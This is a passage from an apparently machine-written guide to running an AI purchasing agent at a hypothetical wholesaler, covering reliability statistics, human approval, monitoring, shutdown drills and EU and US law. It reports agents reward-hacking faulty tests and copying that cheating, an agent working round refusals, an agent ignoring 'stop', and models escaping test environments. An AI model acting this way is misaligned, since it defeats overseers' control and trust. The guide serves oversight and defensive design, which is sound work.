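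A criminal who controlled a supplier's email account could likewise let six weeks of legitimate orders go through before changing the price, so the wholesaler has to keep its limits and monitoring after the trial. In another of Singh's tests, monitoring that could withdraw the agent's permission cut violations from 12 to 3.8 in every 24 assigned tasks, but the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

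### Counting what the company already knows

The rule of three leaves out everything the wholesaler knew before the first live order, including months of test results. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the live record, which is why Littlewood and Strigini preferred it. But a full calculation requires a probability for every possible error rate, and nobody at the wholesaler could honestly supply those probabilities.

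*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the company to state only a belief that it can defend, such as being 90% sure that the agent makes at most one serious error in 10,000 orders. Among all the complete sets of beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

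Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out that worst case for self-driving cars. If there have been no failures, the 90% belief sits at exactly one in 10,000, and the 10% doubt sits just above the rate that the company wants to rule out, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence after *n* clean orders is then at least

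**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

Here *θ* is the prior confidence (0.9), *ε* is the failure rate the company believes the agent achieves (0.0001), and *p* is the failure rate to rule out (0.001).

The wholesaler starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the agent is good, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean order multiplies the odds by about 1.0009, because a good agent is slightly more likely than a bad one to produce it. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 830 clean orders, which takes less than two weeks instead of six.

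| Prior confidence in one error in 10,000 | Clean orders needed to show one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The saving depends on the 90%, which the wholesaler would probably struggle to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all of *n* similar products. Someone who knows only this should give the next product an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, so reaching 90% takes eight comparable agents that all achieved one error in 10,000, and few companies know of even one. They also pointed out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, which is a bigger problem with language models. With 50% in place of 90%, the method requires slightly more orders than the rule of three, so the wholesaler gains nothing.

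A single failure also greatly increases the amount of running needed under this method. In the self-driving example, supporting one claim about the fatality rate would take about 190 million miles with no deaths, but 3.9 billion miles with one death. In the worst case, the company's 90% belief was that the car was nearly perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the 10% doubt was right.

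The doubt can account for most of the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90% of new airliner types have at most one accident in ten million flights and 10% have one in a hundred. A passenger who cannot tell the two groups apart faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. If the wholesaler is 90% sure that its error rate is one in 10,000 but fears a 10% chance that it is one in 100, the expected rate is about one in 900, which is over its tolerance.

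An agent with an error rate of one in 100 is easy to detect because it has less than a 1% chance of completing a week without an error. A single clean week therefore cuts the 10% probability that the agent is this bad to below 0.1%. Most of the remaining weeks are needed to distinguish a good agent from one just over the limit. This supports releasing the agent in stages, because the first few hundred orders are enough to rule out the worst candidates while the caps are still low.

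*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) provides a mathematical basis for staged release. The company calculates how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate. Each period of safe running extends that time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the worst case. If the wholesaler is 90% confident beforehand that the system makes no more than one error in 10,000 orders, and then sees 3,000 clean orders, it can be at least 90% sure that the next 940 or so will also be clean. With no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only about 330.

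The horizon is measured in orders, so a company that doubles the agent's workload reaches it in half the time. A wholesaler extending a successful agent from one warehouse to ten should therefore add the warehouses gradually.

### When the agent or its suppliers change

All these counts apply only if the agent stays the same. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim specify the exact version, the users, the type of failure, the required confidence and the changes that would require a new assessment. The version includes the model, its instructions, the information it looks up, its filters and any software that routes requests between models. A company that rents a model should ask the provider to keep the version unchanged, because otherwise the count may combine results from several agents.

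The strictest position is that any change resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini came close to this position for safety-critical software. A fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A wholesaler that followed this rule might never finish counting, because a new model can arrive before the 29 weeks that clustered errors might require. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 was in use by the end of November.

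Engineers in other industries sometimes use a product's service history as evidence for using it in a new setting, which is called a "proven-in-use" argument. Schäbe and Braband (2015) note in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that most recent versions rest on simple probability models that impose very restrictive conditions.

Conservative Bayesian inference can give a new version partial credit for the old version's clean record. Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a formula for how much testing the new version needs if the company is fairly sure that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the wholesaler's old agent had 830 clean orders, and the wholesaler had the same 90% prior confidence in it as before. If the wholesaler is 99% sure that the new agent is no worse, the new agent needs about 240 clean orders. If the wholesaler is only 80% sure, it needs about 2,190, which is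 more than the old agent needed from scratch, because the 90% confidence was in the old agent and the wholesaler has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

For a new model, even 80% confidence may be too high. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor on a simulated vending business, and after the Stockholm café changed models, its agent went from ordering too much to ordering too little. Confidence of 99% seems reasonable only for small changes whose effects the staff understand, such as correcting a supplier's telephone number.

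Regression tests can increase confidence in a new version. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends turning each failure in live use into a permanent test case, which a new version passes only if it succeeds in every repeated run. The wholesaler's collection would soon include tests for the wrong unit, the forgotten order and the false price rise. Passing shows that old faults have not returned, but a new model may have faults that no test covers yet.

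A sensible policy for the wholesaler depends on what has changed.

| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| New model | Starts again, with the new agent in shadow running while the old one keeps ordering |
| New instructions or memory system | Starts again at one-by-one approval, unless tests support giving some credit |
| New tool | Starts again for every kind of order that could use the tool |
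| New supplier | Continues for existing suppliers, while a person approves the new supplier's orders |
| New product range or a seasonal rush | Continues for the old range, with a separate count for the new orders |
| New definition of a serious error | Continues after staff have scored the old orders again |

Running the new agent in shadow mode alongside the old one also reduces checking. Because both work from the same stock and emails, staff can concentrate on the orders where they differ and check only a sample of the rest.

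## Human approval, monitoring and stopping the agent

An agent that has earned wider autonomy sends most of its orders before anyone reads them. The wholesaler still has to decide which orders a person reviews before they are sent, how to detect problems in the rest, and how to stop the agent without running out of stock.

### Which orders a person should approve

The hypothetical wholesaler's staff would need about 17 hours a week to approve all 500 weekly orders at two minutes each. Spending ten minutes on each of the 40 riskiest orders would take less than seven hours, and would give staff enough time to check the stock, look at past orders and call the supplier for each one.

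The approval threshold is the order value or risk level above which a person must approve. Value alone picks the wrong orders. A duplicate napkin order costs the same $800 as a good one, and a $200 order of thickener for the hospital matters more than either. The wholesaler might send these to a person:

- the first three orders from any new supplier
- orders for at least twice a product's usual quantity
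- fresh food worth more than $1,000
- any change to an order for the hospital
- orders that the gateway refused but the agent still proposes

Requiring human approval for every order makes sense during the few weeks when the wholesaler is collecting evidence on each one. As a permanent arrangement, it may be less safe as well as slower, because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a filter sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and deliberately chose hard cases, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact percentages.

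The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. If the filter sent most routine actions for review, a malicious request that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. If the filter sent about a quarter of routine actions, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless requests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants agents to escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. These companies sell agents, so they also have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but the experiments mostly support their views.

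### How well approvers catch mistakes

People miss many bad requests even when they know their job is to find them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

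People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions. For a second group, an AI model let routine actions through and referred doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven, and people approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly set them to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these people may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. A buyer could similarly approve extra gloves because they might be useful.

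What the approver sees makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 960 requests, half of them unsafe, from agents doing office work and procurement.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
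| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each row covers only 20 people. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts.

For a rough comparison of the wholesaler's two options, suppose a quick look catches 45% of errors, as the short description did, and a careful look catches 76%. Reading 40 orders carefully would then catch as many errors as reading all 500 quickly if those 40 contained 59% of the errors. The wholesaler can check whether its rules select a larger share than that by applying them to the errors from replays and shadow running.

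Both catch rates are probably optimistic for daily work, where bad orders are rare. If one order in 1,000 contained a serious error, someone who read every order would see one about every two weeks. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but improvement alone would not explain why the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

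Approvers are also poor at judging how well they have checked an agent's work. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

So the wholesaler has to keep testing its approvers with planted errors, a method that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests. If the wholesaler adds two bad orders a week to the 40, it will have planted 20 after ten weeks. The gateway must withdraw any planted order the approver lets through. If the approver catches 15, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Planted errors also give the approver something to find. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers and not letting anyone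 approve an order they would benefit from, such as a salesperson waiting for the stock.

### What an approver must see

People switch approval off when they get too many prompts with too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

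An order can also look harmless on its own but be wrong because of what came before. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

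They propose that the approval screen show the user's original limits word for word, show the exact action that will run, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to its evidence. For an order of 80 cases of napkins, the wholesaler's screen might look like this.

| On the screen | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Twice the usual order, with 40 cases already on the way | Gateway |
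| Manager's limit | "Keep about 20 cases spare" | The manager's original message |
| Exact order | 80 cases for $1,600, delivery in three days | The order held at the gateway |
| Combined effect | 170 cases in all, or 17 days' sales | Stock count and open orders, both linked |
| Agent's reason | "Routine restock before the holidays" | Agent |

The agent's reason comes last because it is the least reliable entry. The reason will omit the 40 cases on their way if the agent has forgotten them, and it may repeat the excuse given in a malicious email. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, also puts the system's warning before the agent's words. It describes a safer design for phones, in which the approver can approve a request with one tap only if it has no warning, and can refuse requests but not approve them while the phone is locked.

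No request should approve itself because nobody answered. If the buyer is at lunch, the order waits, and the backup program covers essentials.

A refusal must also apply when the agent tries to do the same thing another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If a buyer refuses an order for 80 cases of napkins, the gateway should therefore send any other napkin order that day to the same buyer for approval, whatever the supplier.

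### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 500 orders without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on the same model, as the shopkeeper and its lenient CEO did in Project Vend. Two copies of a model have the same training, so if one takes "40 PL" on a price list to mean 40 cases when it means 40 pallets, the other probably will too.

Human approval catches fewer errors when the reviewer is prone to the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent makes one serious error in 1,000 orders and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the error, one order in 10,000 is approved with a serious error. But if half the agent's errors come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the others, and the rate rises to about one order in 1,800.

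Using another company's model as the reviewer should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text can still make the same ones. Giving the reviewer different information also helps. It can notice a duplicate order if it reads the stock database, because it then doesn't depend on agent notes that may leave the first order out. The reviewer should be able to block an order or send it to a person, but never to raise a limit.

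Some monitoring does not need a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor from ordinary software that records where each file came from and compares the result with the user's limits. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When its warnings blocked actions, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one small model and from 58 to 7 on another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

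### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

A wholesaler may run several ordering agents that read one another's records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent in such a group cheats. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway.

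When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as reversed after an audit cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was marked "accepted".

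In one of the experiments, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a shared model does not always mean a shared fault. The reviewer had to decide whether code broke a stated rule, which is easier than noticing that an order nobody mentioned is already on its way. But the record still showed how the cheat was done, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it there cheated themselves, although it was nearly always marked "rejected".

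In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat get accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

These results may not transfer to purchasing. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no program could pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the wholesaler's agents could be in a similar situation whenever a limit blocks a task. If one agent splits an order to get under the cap, and the shared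 record marks every part "approved", other agents might split their orders too.

The agents need to see only the product, quantity and delivery date of existing orders. Hiding their reasoning and rejected proposals from one another seems sensible, although Vaid leaves to future research whether removing a rejected cheat stops cheating from spreading. Each batch of orders should start in a new session. Before going live, the wholesaler should test its agents as a group, with a rule-breaking order marked "approved" in the record, because testing each agent alone would not reveal the effect.

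### Signals and alarms

No standard list exists of the signals to monitor in an ordering agent. In a March report on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) found gaps, open questions and repeated calls for more guidance. The wholesaler can start from its failure table and identify the signals that would reveal each failure soonest.

| Signal | Alarm | Fault it could reveal | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
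| Order size against history | At least twice the usual quantity | Wrong unit | Seconds |
| Ceiling use | More than $20,000 in an hour | Loop | Under an hour |
| Refusals under the stock cap | One | Forgotten orders | About an hour |
| New supplier or bank details | Any | Fraud | Same day, if someone rings a known number |
| Cancellations | Five in a day | Misread price list | About a day |
| Stock on the shelf and on order | The backup program has to buy | Missed order | A day |

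A person or a program has to act on each alarm, and the two-hour hold gives them time. A loop that places 30 orders an hour at $800 each passes $20,000 and triggers the alarm after about 50 minutes, when all its orders are still at the gateway and can be withdrawn at no cost. Without the hold, the same alarm would come after a loss of about $8,000, since 40% of the money spent is usually not recovered.

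In the slower fault, the agent forgets its napkin order every half hour and places it again. This spends only $1,600 an hour, too little to set off the spending alarm. If the first, correct order goes in at 9:00, duplicates follow at 9:30 and 10:00, and the stock cap blocks the next one at 10:30. Refusals then come twice an hour, too slowly to trigger the automatic cut-off. But an alarm on the first refusal goes off at 10:30, an hour before the first duplicate leaves the gateway at 11:30.

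The backup program's first napkin purchase reveals a missed order after one day, rather than after five days, when the shelf would be empty.

Counts such as cancellations need a calculation because some happen every day. Suppose the wholesaler normally has two cancellations a day and a fault would triple that to six. If cancellations occur independently, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random counts, gives the following.

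| Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cancellations | One every 19 working days | 71% |
| 6 cancellations | One every 60 working days | 55% |
| 7 cancellations | One every 221 working days | 39% |

One false alarm a month is acceptable for catching most faults on the first day, so five looks right. Alarms on single orders are less likely to stay useful. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of 500 orders a week produces five false alarms a week. If a serious error occurs every two weeks on average and the alarm has an 80% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 13 is real. Checking the alarms takes less than an hour a week, but staff will come to assume they are false unless planted errors keep them alert.

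A buyer should also scan all of the day's orders at 4 p.m., an hour before the napkin supplier's deadline for free cancellation. This catches unusual orders that no alarm is set to detect and supports the one-day limit in the worst-case loss formula.

The approvers need monitoring as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Signs of it are a growing approval queue, approvals that take seconds instead of minutes, and long runs without a refusal.

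### Stopping the agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Typing "stop" only sends the agent another message, and it may keep acting in the meantime. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this failure, in which an agent continues after people try to interrupt it, among the ways delegation goes wrong. The wholesaler's stop button therefore has to act on the gateway and the logins.

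TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments or broke into outside systems. One intrusion by a Claude model went undetected for months. That October, the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the fullest official guidance on such incidents.

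The agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the practices are meant especially for organisations whose models are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that use highly capable agents.

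A wholesaler can use the same stages, but its plan should define an incident more widely, to cover any serious error whatever the cause. The agencies count unauthorised financial transactions only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to make them. That definition excludes an order caused by a malicious email, and a mistaken but permitted order for 4,000 cases of napkins. The agencies' idea of a near-miss is also useful, because a bad order that the gateway refused reveals a weakness in the agent before any money is lost.

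For the wholesaler, a full stop would go like this:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, including those of every copy, and close the gateway to new proposals. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds that a stop should withdraw open approval requests, so that a late tap on "approve" releases nothing.
2. Keep all unreleased orders at the gateway until a buyer has read them.
3. Cancel bad orders that suppliers already have, starting with fresh food and the earliest cancellation deadlines. The buyer needs a separate login for this, because the agent's no longer works.
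4. Switch to the reorder-point software, with its own $10,000 a day, and have buyers place other urgent orders by hand.
5. Reconcile the gateway's approvals with suppliers' confirmations, deliveries and payments.
6. Decide whether the agent may restart, and with what limits.

Steps 4 and 5 affect each other. If the wholesaler cancels 40 cases of napkins but leaves them on the list of goods on order, the fallback program will wait for a delivery that isn't coming. Staff should correct the list as each supplier confirms a cancellation. A wholesaler should not delay stopping the agent to collect evidence, although the agencies list doing so before shutdown. Its software should save the agent's memory and messages automatically.

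### The harm that stopping can do

The fallback's $10,000 covers an eighth of an average day's orders. If napkins reach their reorder point and nobody orders them for more than two days, the shelf will be empty before the delivery arrives, and cream will run out sooner. Stopping the agent can also interrupt a job halfway. If the agent has cancelled one carrier but not yet booked another, a lorry-load of chilled food has no transport until a person notices.

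Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that poor visibility into an AI system can lead a company to suspend the whole system when stopping part of it would be enough. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what would happen if they did nothing.

The wholesaler therefore needs smaller stops ready. If one supplier's price list is wrong, the gateway can block orders to that supplier and allow orders to the other 119. If the agent has started losing track of orders, every product is at risk, so the agent should stop completely. When nobody knows the cause, a one-hour pause is a reasonable first step. The delay matters only for orders with a deadline, such as those for cream, and a buyer can release these by hand.

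The agencies advise running drills. A drill is the only safe way to discover problems such as buyers' logins that don't work or a missing telephone number for the dairy. The wholesaler could hold one each quarter on a quiet morning, time how long it takes from the alarm until no order can go out, and then run on the fallback until lunch.

The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before a restart. At the wholesaler, someone outside the team that runs the agent should confirm that staff have found the cause, that the fix passes a test built from the incident, and that the order records agree again. The agent then returns to one-by-one approval in a new session, without the notes it made during the fault. If staff can't find the cause, the fallback and the buyers should keep placing the orders, even if the agent has worked perfectly since.

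It is less clear who should do what when the cause of an incident lies in a rented model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is settled, the wholesaler's contract should include the model provider's emergency contact and its promise to keep its logs.

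## Which laws and standards apply

Once the agent is running, an auditor, customer or regulator will want to know which rules it meets. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law, but not for lacking a certificate. A customer can still refuse to sign a contract without one, and an auditor can report that the company's controls don't work. Guidance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires companies to follow it.

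The invented wholesaler has so far traded only in the United States. Suppose it opens a depot in the Netherlands and uses the agent there too, which brings it under EU law.

### Why buying napkins is not "high-risk" in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. The second is to have an intended purpose on a closed list of uses, which covers eight areas, such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but does not include buying inventory.

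The possible loss of $48,000 in a day does not put the agent on the Act's list, because the list is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act leaves companies free to risk their own money.

The maker's intended purpose decides the classification, so human approval doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, even if it reduces a wholesaler's losses. The vendor's marketing matters more. According to the European Commission, an agent can count as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost any business task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote them. The wholesaler's contract should therefore describe the agent as a tool for ordering stock and arranging deliveries.

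Checking a new supplier's finances comes closer to being on the list, because the list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that examines only a company's accounts is outside it. If the supplier is a self-employed baker, the agent should examine only the bakery's business data, not the baker's personal finances.

Some lighter duties also apply to ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, the maker of an AI system that deals directly with people has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The agent should therefore identify itself as an AI when it emails suppliers' sales staff. Companies must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

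### When an agent becomes high-risk

The same software can become high-risk if the company gives it another job. This table applies the draft guidelines to some jobs that an operational agent might do.

| The agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restocks napkins | No | The list does not include purchasing |
| Tracks parcels and reports problems only to the employee in charge | No | It helps with the work and does not judge the worker |
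| Sends the nearest available driver | Generally no | Location and availability are neutral facts |
| Gives the best shifts to drivers who accept the most jobs | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Rates warehouse staff on items picked per hour | Yes | It evaluates performance |
| Detects dangerous wear in a water company's pumps | Possibly | It may be a safety component of critical infrastructure |

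An agent that assigns work to staff is high-risk if it uses facts about the person, such as punctuality, customer ratings or response times, rather than facts about the job. Assigning forklift work only to people with a forklift permit does not make an agent high-risk, because the job requires the permit. A firm that withholds delivery slots from drivers who respond slowly is using a high-risk system, even if it regards the software as a route planner.

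If one agent scores drivers and another uses those scores to assign routes, the European Commission would treat the pair as one high-risk system, so splitting the work between agents does not avoid that classification. This matters because delivery software often starts with neutral data and adds ratings later.

A buyer can also take on the maker's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose the agent records who unpacked each delivery, and the wholesaler's warehouse manager asks it to rank the staff by speed. The vendor sold the agent for ordering, so under the Act the wholesaler may become the provider of a new high-risk system. The wholesaler would then have to document, test and assess the system, which is far more work than following a vendor's instructions.

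The **critical infrastructure** entry covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the draft guidelines, the user must also be an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical. The entry does not cover food distribution, so an agent that sends chilled food to the wrong depot can make people ill without being high-risk, although food safety law still applies.

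Agents that look after equipment are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, AI is a safety component if it detects a need for maintenance and skipping that maintenance could directly cause physical harm. But one of the guidelines' examples, a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, is not a safety component because separate safety systems keep working without it. An independent backup can therefore affect an agent's legal status as well as its worst-case loss.

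The Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component after the Commission had published its draft. A safety function is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union explains that this excludes systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that orders chlorine for a water company is meant for purchasing, but the water could become unsafe if the agent missed an order and nothing else caught the mistake. I would not assume that such an agent is exempt, and a company using one needs legal advice.

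### When the high-risk rules start

Most of the EU's high-risk AI rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) dates the Omnibus to 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as allocating work based on workers' behaviour, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

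The delay reflects how little technical guidance is ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written for the Act and published in the EU's Official Journal, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission's classification guidelines are still a non-binding draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

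A type of system already on the EU market before the Act's cut-off date can stay there without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption is less useful for agents than for most software, because vendors replace the language model several times a year, and doing so could well be a significant change.

A delivery firm should not leave all its compliance work until 2027, because the ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out. The ban covers a camera that reports an angry driver to the dispatcher, but not one that detects a drowsy driver, because the draft guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

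### Decisions about people

Data protection law already applies to agents that make decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the outcome. (The Commission proposed rewording this article in November 2025, so companies should check the text in force.)

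Ceasing to order from the self-employed baker might be a decision about a person if the baker sells most of their bread to the wholesaler, whereas ordering napkins from a limited company is not. The wholesaler can avoid the question by having a buyer, rather than the agent, decide when to drop any supplier who is an individual.

The buyer must really make the decision, though. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A manager who takes two seconds to confirm an agent's ranking of drivers is in a similar position to that lender. Approval from the reviewers who accepted most of an agent's unsafe requests based on a short description would be poor evidence of human judgement.

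GDPR also affects the records of an agent's actions kept for accountability, because suppliers' emails contain names, telephone numbers and sometimes details of someone's illness. The wholesaler can keep them for four years if it needs them to defend against a claim, but it should write down that reason, restrict who can read them and set a date for deletion.

**The Platform Work Directive** goes further for firms that organise work through apps. It covers both employees and the self-employed. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists workers' rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must reply to a worker's request for review within two weeks.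 A wholesaler whose drivers deliver only its own goods is probably outside the directive, because organising their work is a minor part of the wholesaler's business.

A directive binds private companies only through national law, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before it, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed laws and found that about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A delivery firm in Amsterdam therefore has to follow GDPR today and prepare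 for a Dutch law whose details may differ from Italy's.

### What a listed company must prove

If the wholesaler listed its shares in the United States, its auditors would examine the agent much more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance director to certify the company's accounts. Management must also assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

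These controls are meant to keep the accounts accurate, not to ensure good purchasing. Like the three-way match, they can all work while the agent buys 4,000 cases of napkins instead of 40. The mistake makes the accounts wrong if the napkins lose value and nobody records the loss, or if an unrecorded order leaves a debt out of the books.

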